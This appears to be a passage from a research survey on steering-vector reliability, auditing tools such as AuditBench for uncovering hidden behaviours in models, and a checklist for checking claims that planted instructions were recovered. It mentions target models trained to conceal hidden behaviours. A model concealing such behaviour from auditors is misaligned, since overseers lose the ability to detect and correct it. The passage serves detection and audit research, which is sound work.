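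A steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on many questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets and found that the vectors had the wrong effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They measured changes in logits rather than in sampled answers, so sampling noise can't explain these reversals.

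A mean much shorter than the individual differences it averages is a warning sign. On the datasets that were hardest to steer, Braun found that the differences were on average more than four times as long as their mean, the steering vector, because they pointed in conflicting directions. If the differences all had the same length, a ratio of four would mean that their average cosine with the steering vector was only 0.25.

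Some vectors detect a behaviour well, but adding them consistently steers the model away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in individual attention heads for every combination they tried of three models and five concepts, such as seeking wealth or refusing requests. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a text that showed wealth-seeking above one that didn't 97% of the time, but adding more of it steadily made the model less inclined to seek wealth. Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest cases, so their examples don't show how common such vectors are.

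Adding an inverted vector usually made later attention heads respond as if the concept were absent. Torop and colleagues used this to decide when to reverse a vector, without generating and scoring any responses. On vectors whose effect they already knew, the method made the right decision 82% of the time. Applying it to an established technique that steers several heads at once improved results in 27 of 30 experiments.

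A failed steering test is weak evidence that a vector has nothing to do with the instruction. The observer should try other layers, other strengths and the opposite sign, then test the best setting on new queries, because the best of many settings will look good partly by chance. Luo and colleagues also recommend running the test on vectors whose degree of alignment with the target is known, to check that it could have succeeded.

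### Text or activations at equal cost

No published study appears to compare pooling text with averaging activations using equal resources. *AuditBench* comes closest. Its agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that use activations did worse than the best text tools. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against revealing it, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The best text tool reached 86.6% on these models.

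These results support starting with text, but Sheshadri and colleagues didn't control for how much computation each method used. The agent's budget of 25,000 tokens excluded the tools' output, and some text tools generated many extra responses. The activation tools also didn't include a difference-in-means vector between the suspect model and a clean version, which worked well for Minder and colleagues. A fair comparison would give both methods the same responses and count all the computation, including any used to train a verbaliser.

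### A checklist for a claimed recovery

1. **Claim.** Decide whether the claim is about the text, the behaviour, the prediction of responses or a vector, and look for the test that fits it.
2. **Choices made in advance.** Check that the researchers fixed the layer, steering strength and definition of success before they saw the test results.
3. **Planted instructions.** Count the different instructions rather than the runs, note how many guesses the method had, and compute an interval.
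4. **False alarms.** Find the rate on matched clean models, then work out how often a positive finding would be right given how common such instructions are.
5. **New queries.** Look for queries where the rule should apply and others where it should make no difference.
6. **Rivals.** Compare the text with an empty prompt, a plain description and a close alternative, using new responses.
7. **Shuffling.** Repeat the entire recovery on shuffled responses.
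8. **Other vectors.** Compare the vector with random ones that disturb the model equally and with one for a competing instruction.
9. **Both directions.** Check that adding the vector strengthens the behaviour and removing it weakens it, and ask for the share of queries that moved the wrong way.
10. **Stability.** Compare vectors from separate halves of the data, each with its own baseline, and from different prompt formats.
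11. **Text alone.** Give a capable current model the same visible text and see what it recovers.
12. **Negative results.** Before accepting that there is no instruction, plant one of the suspected strength and check that the method finds it.
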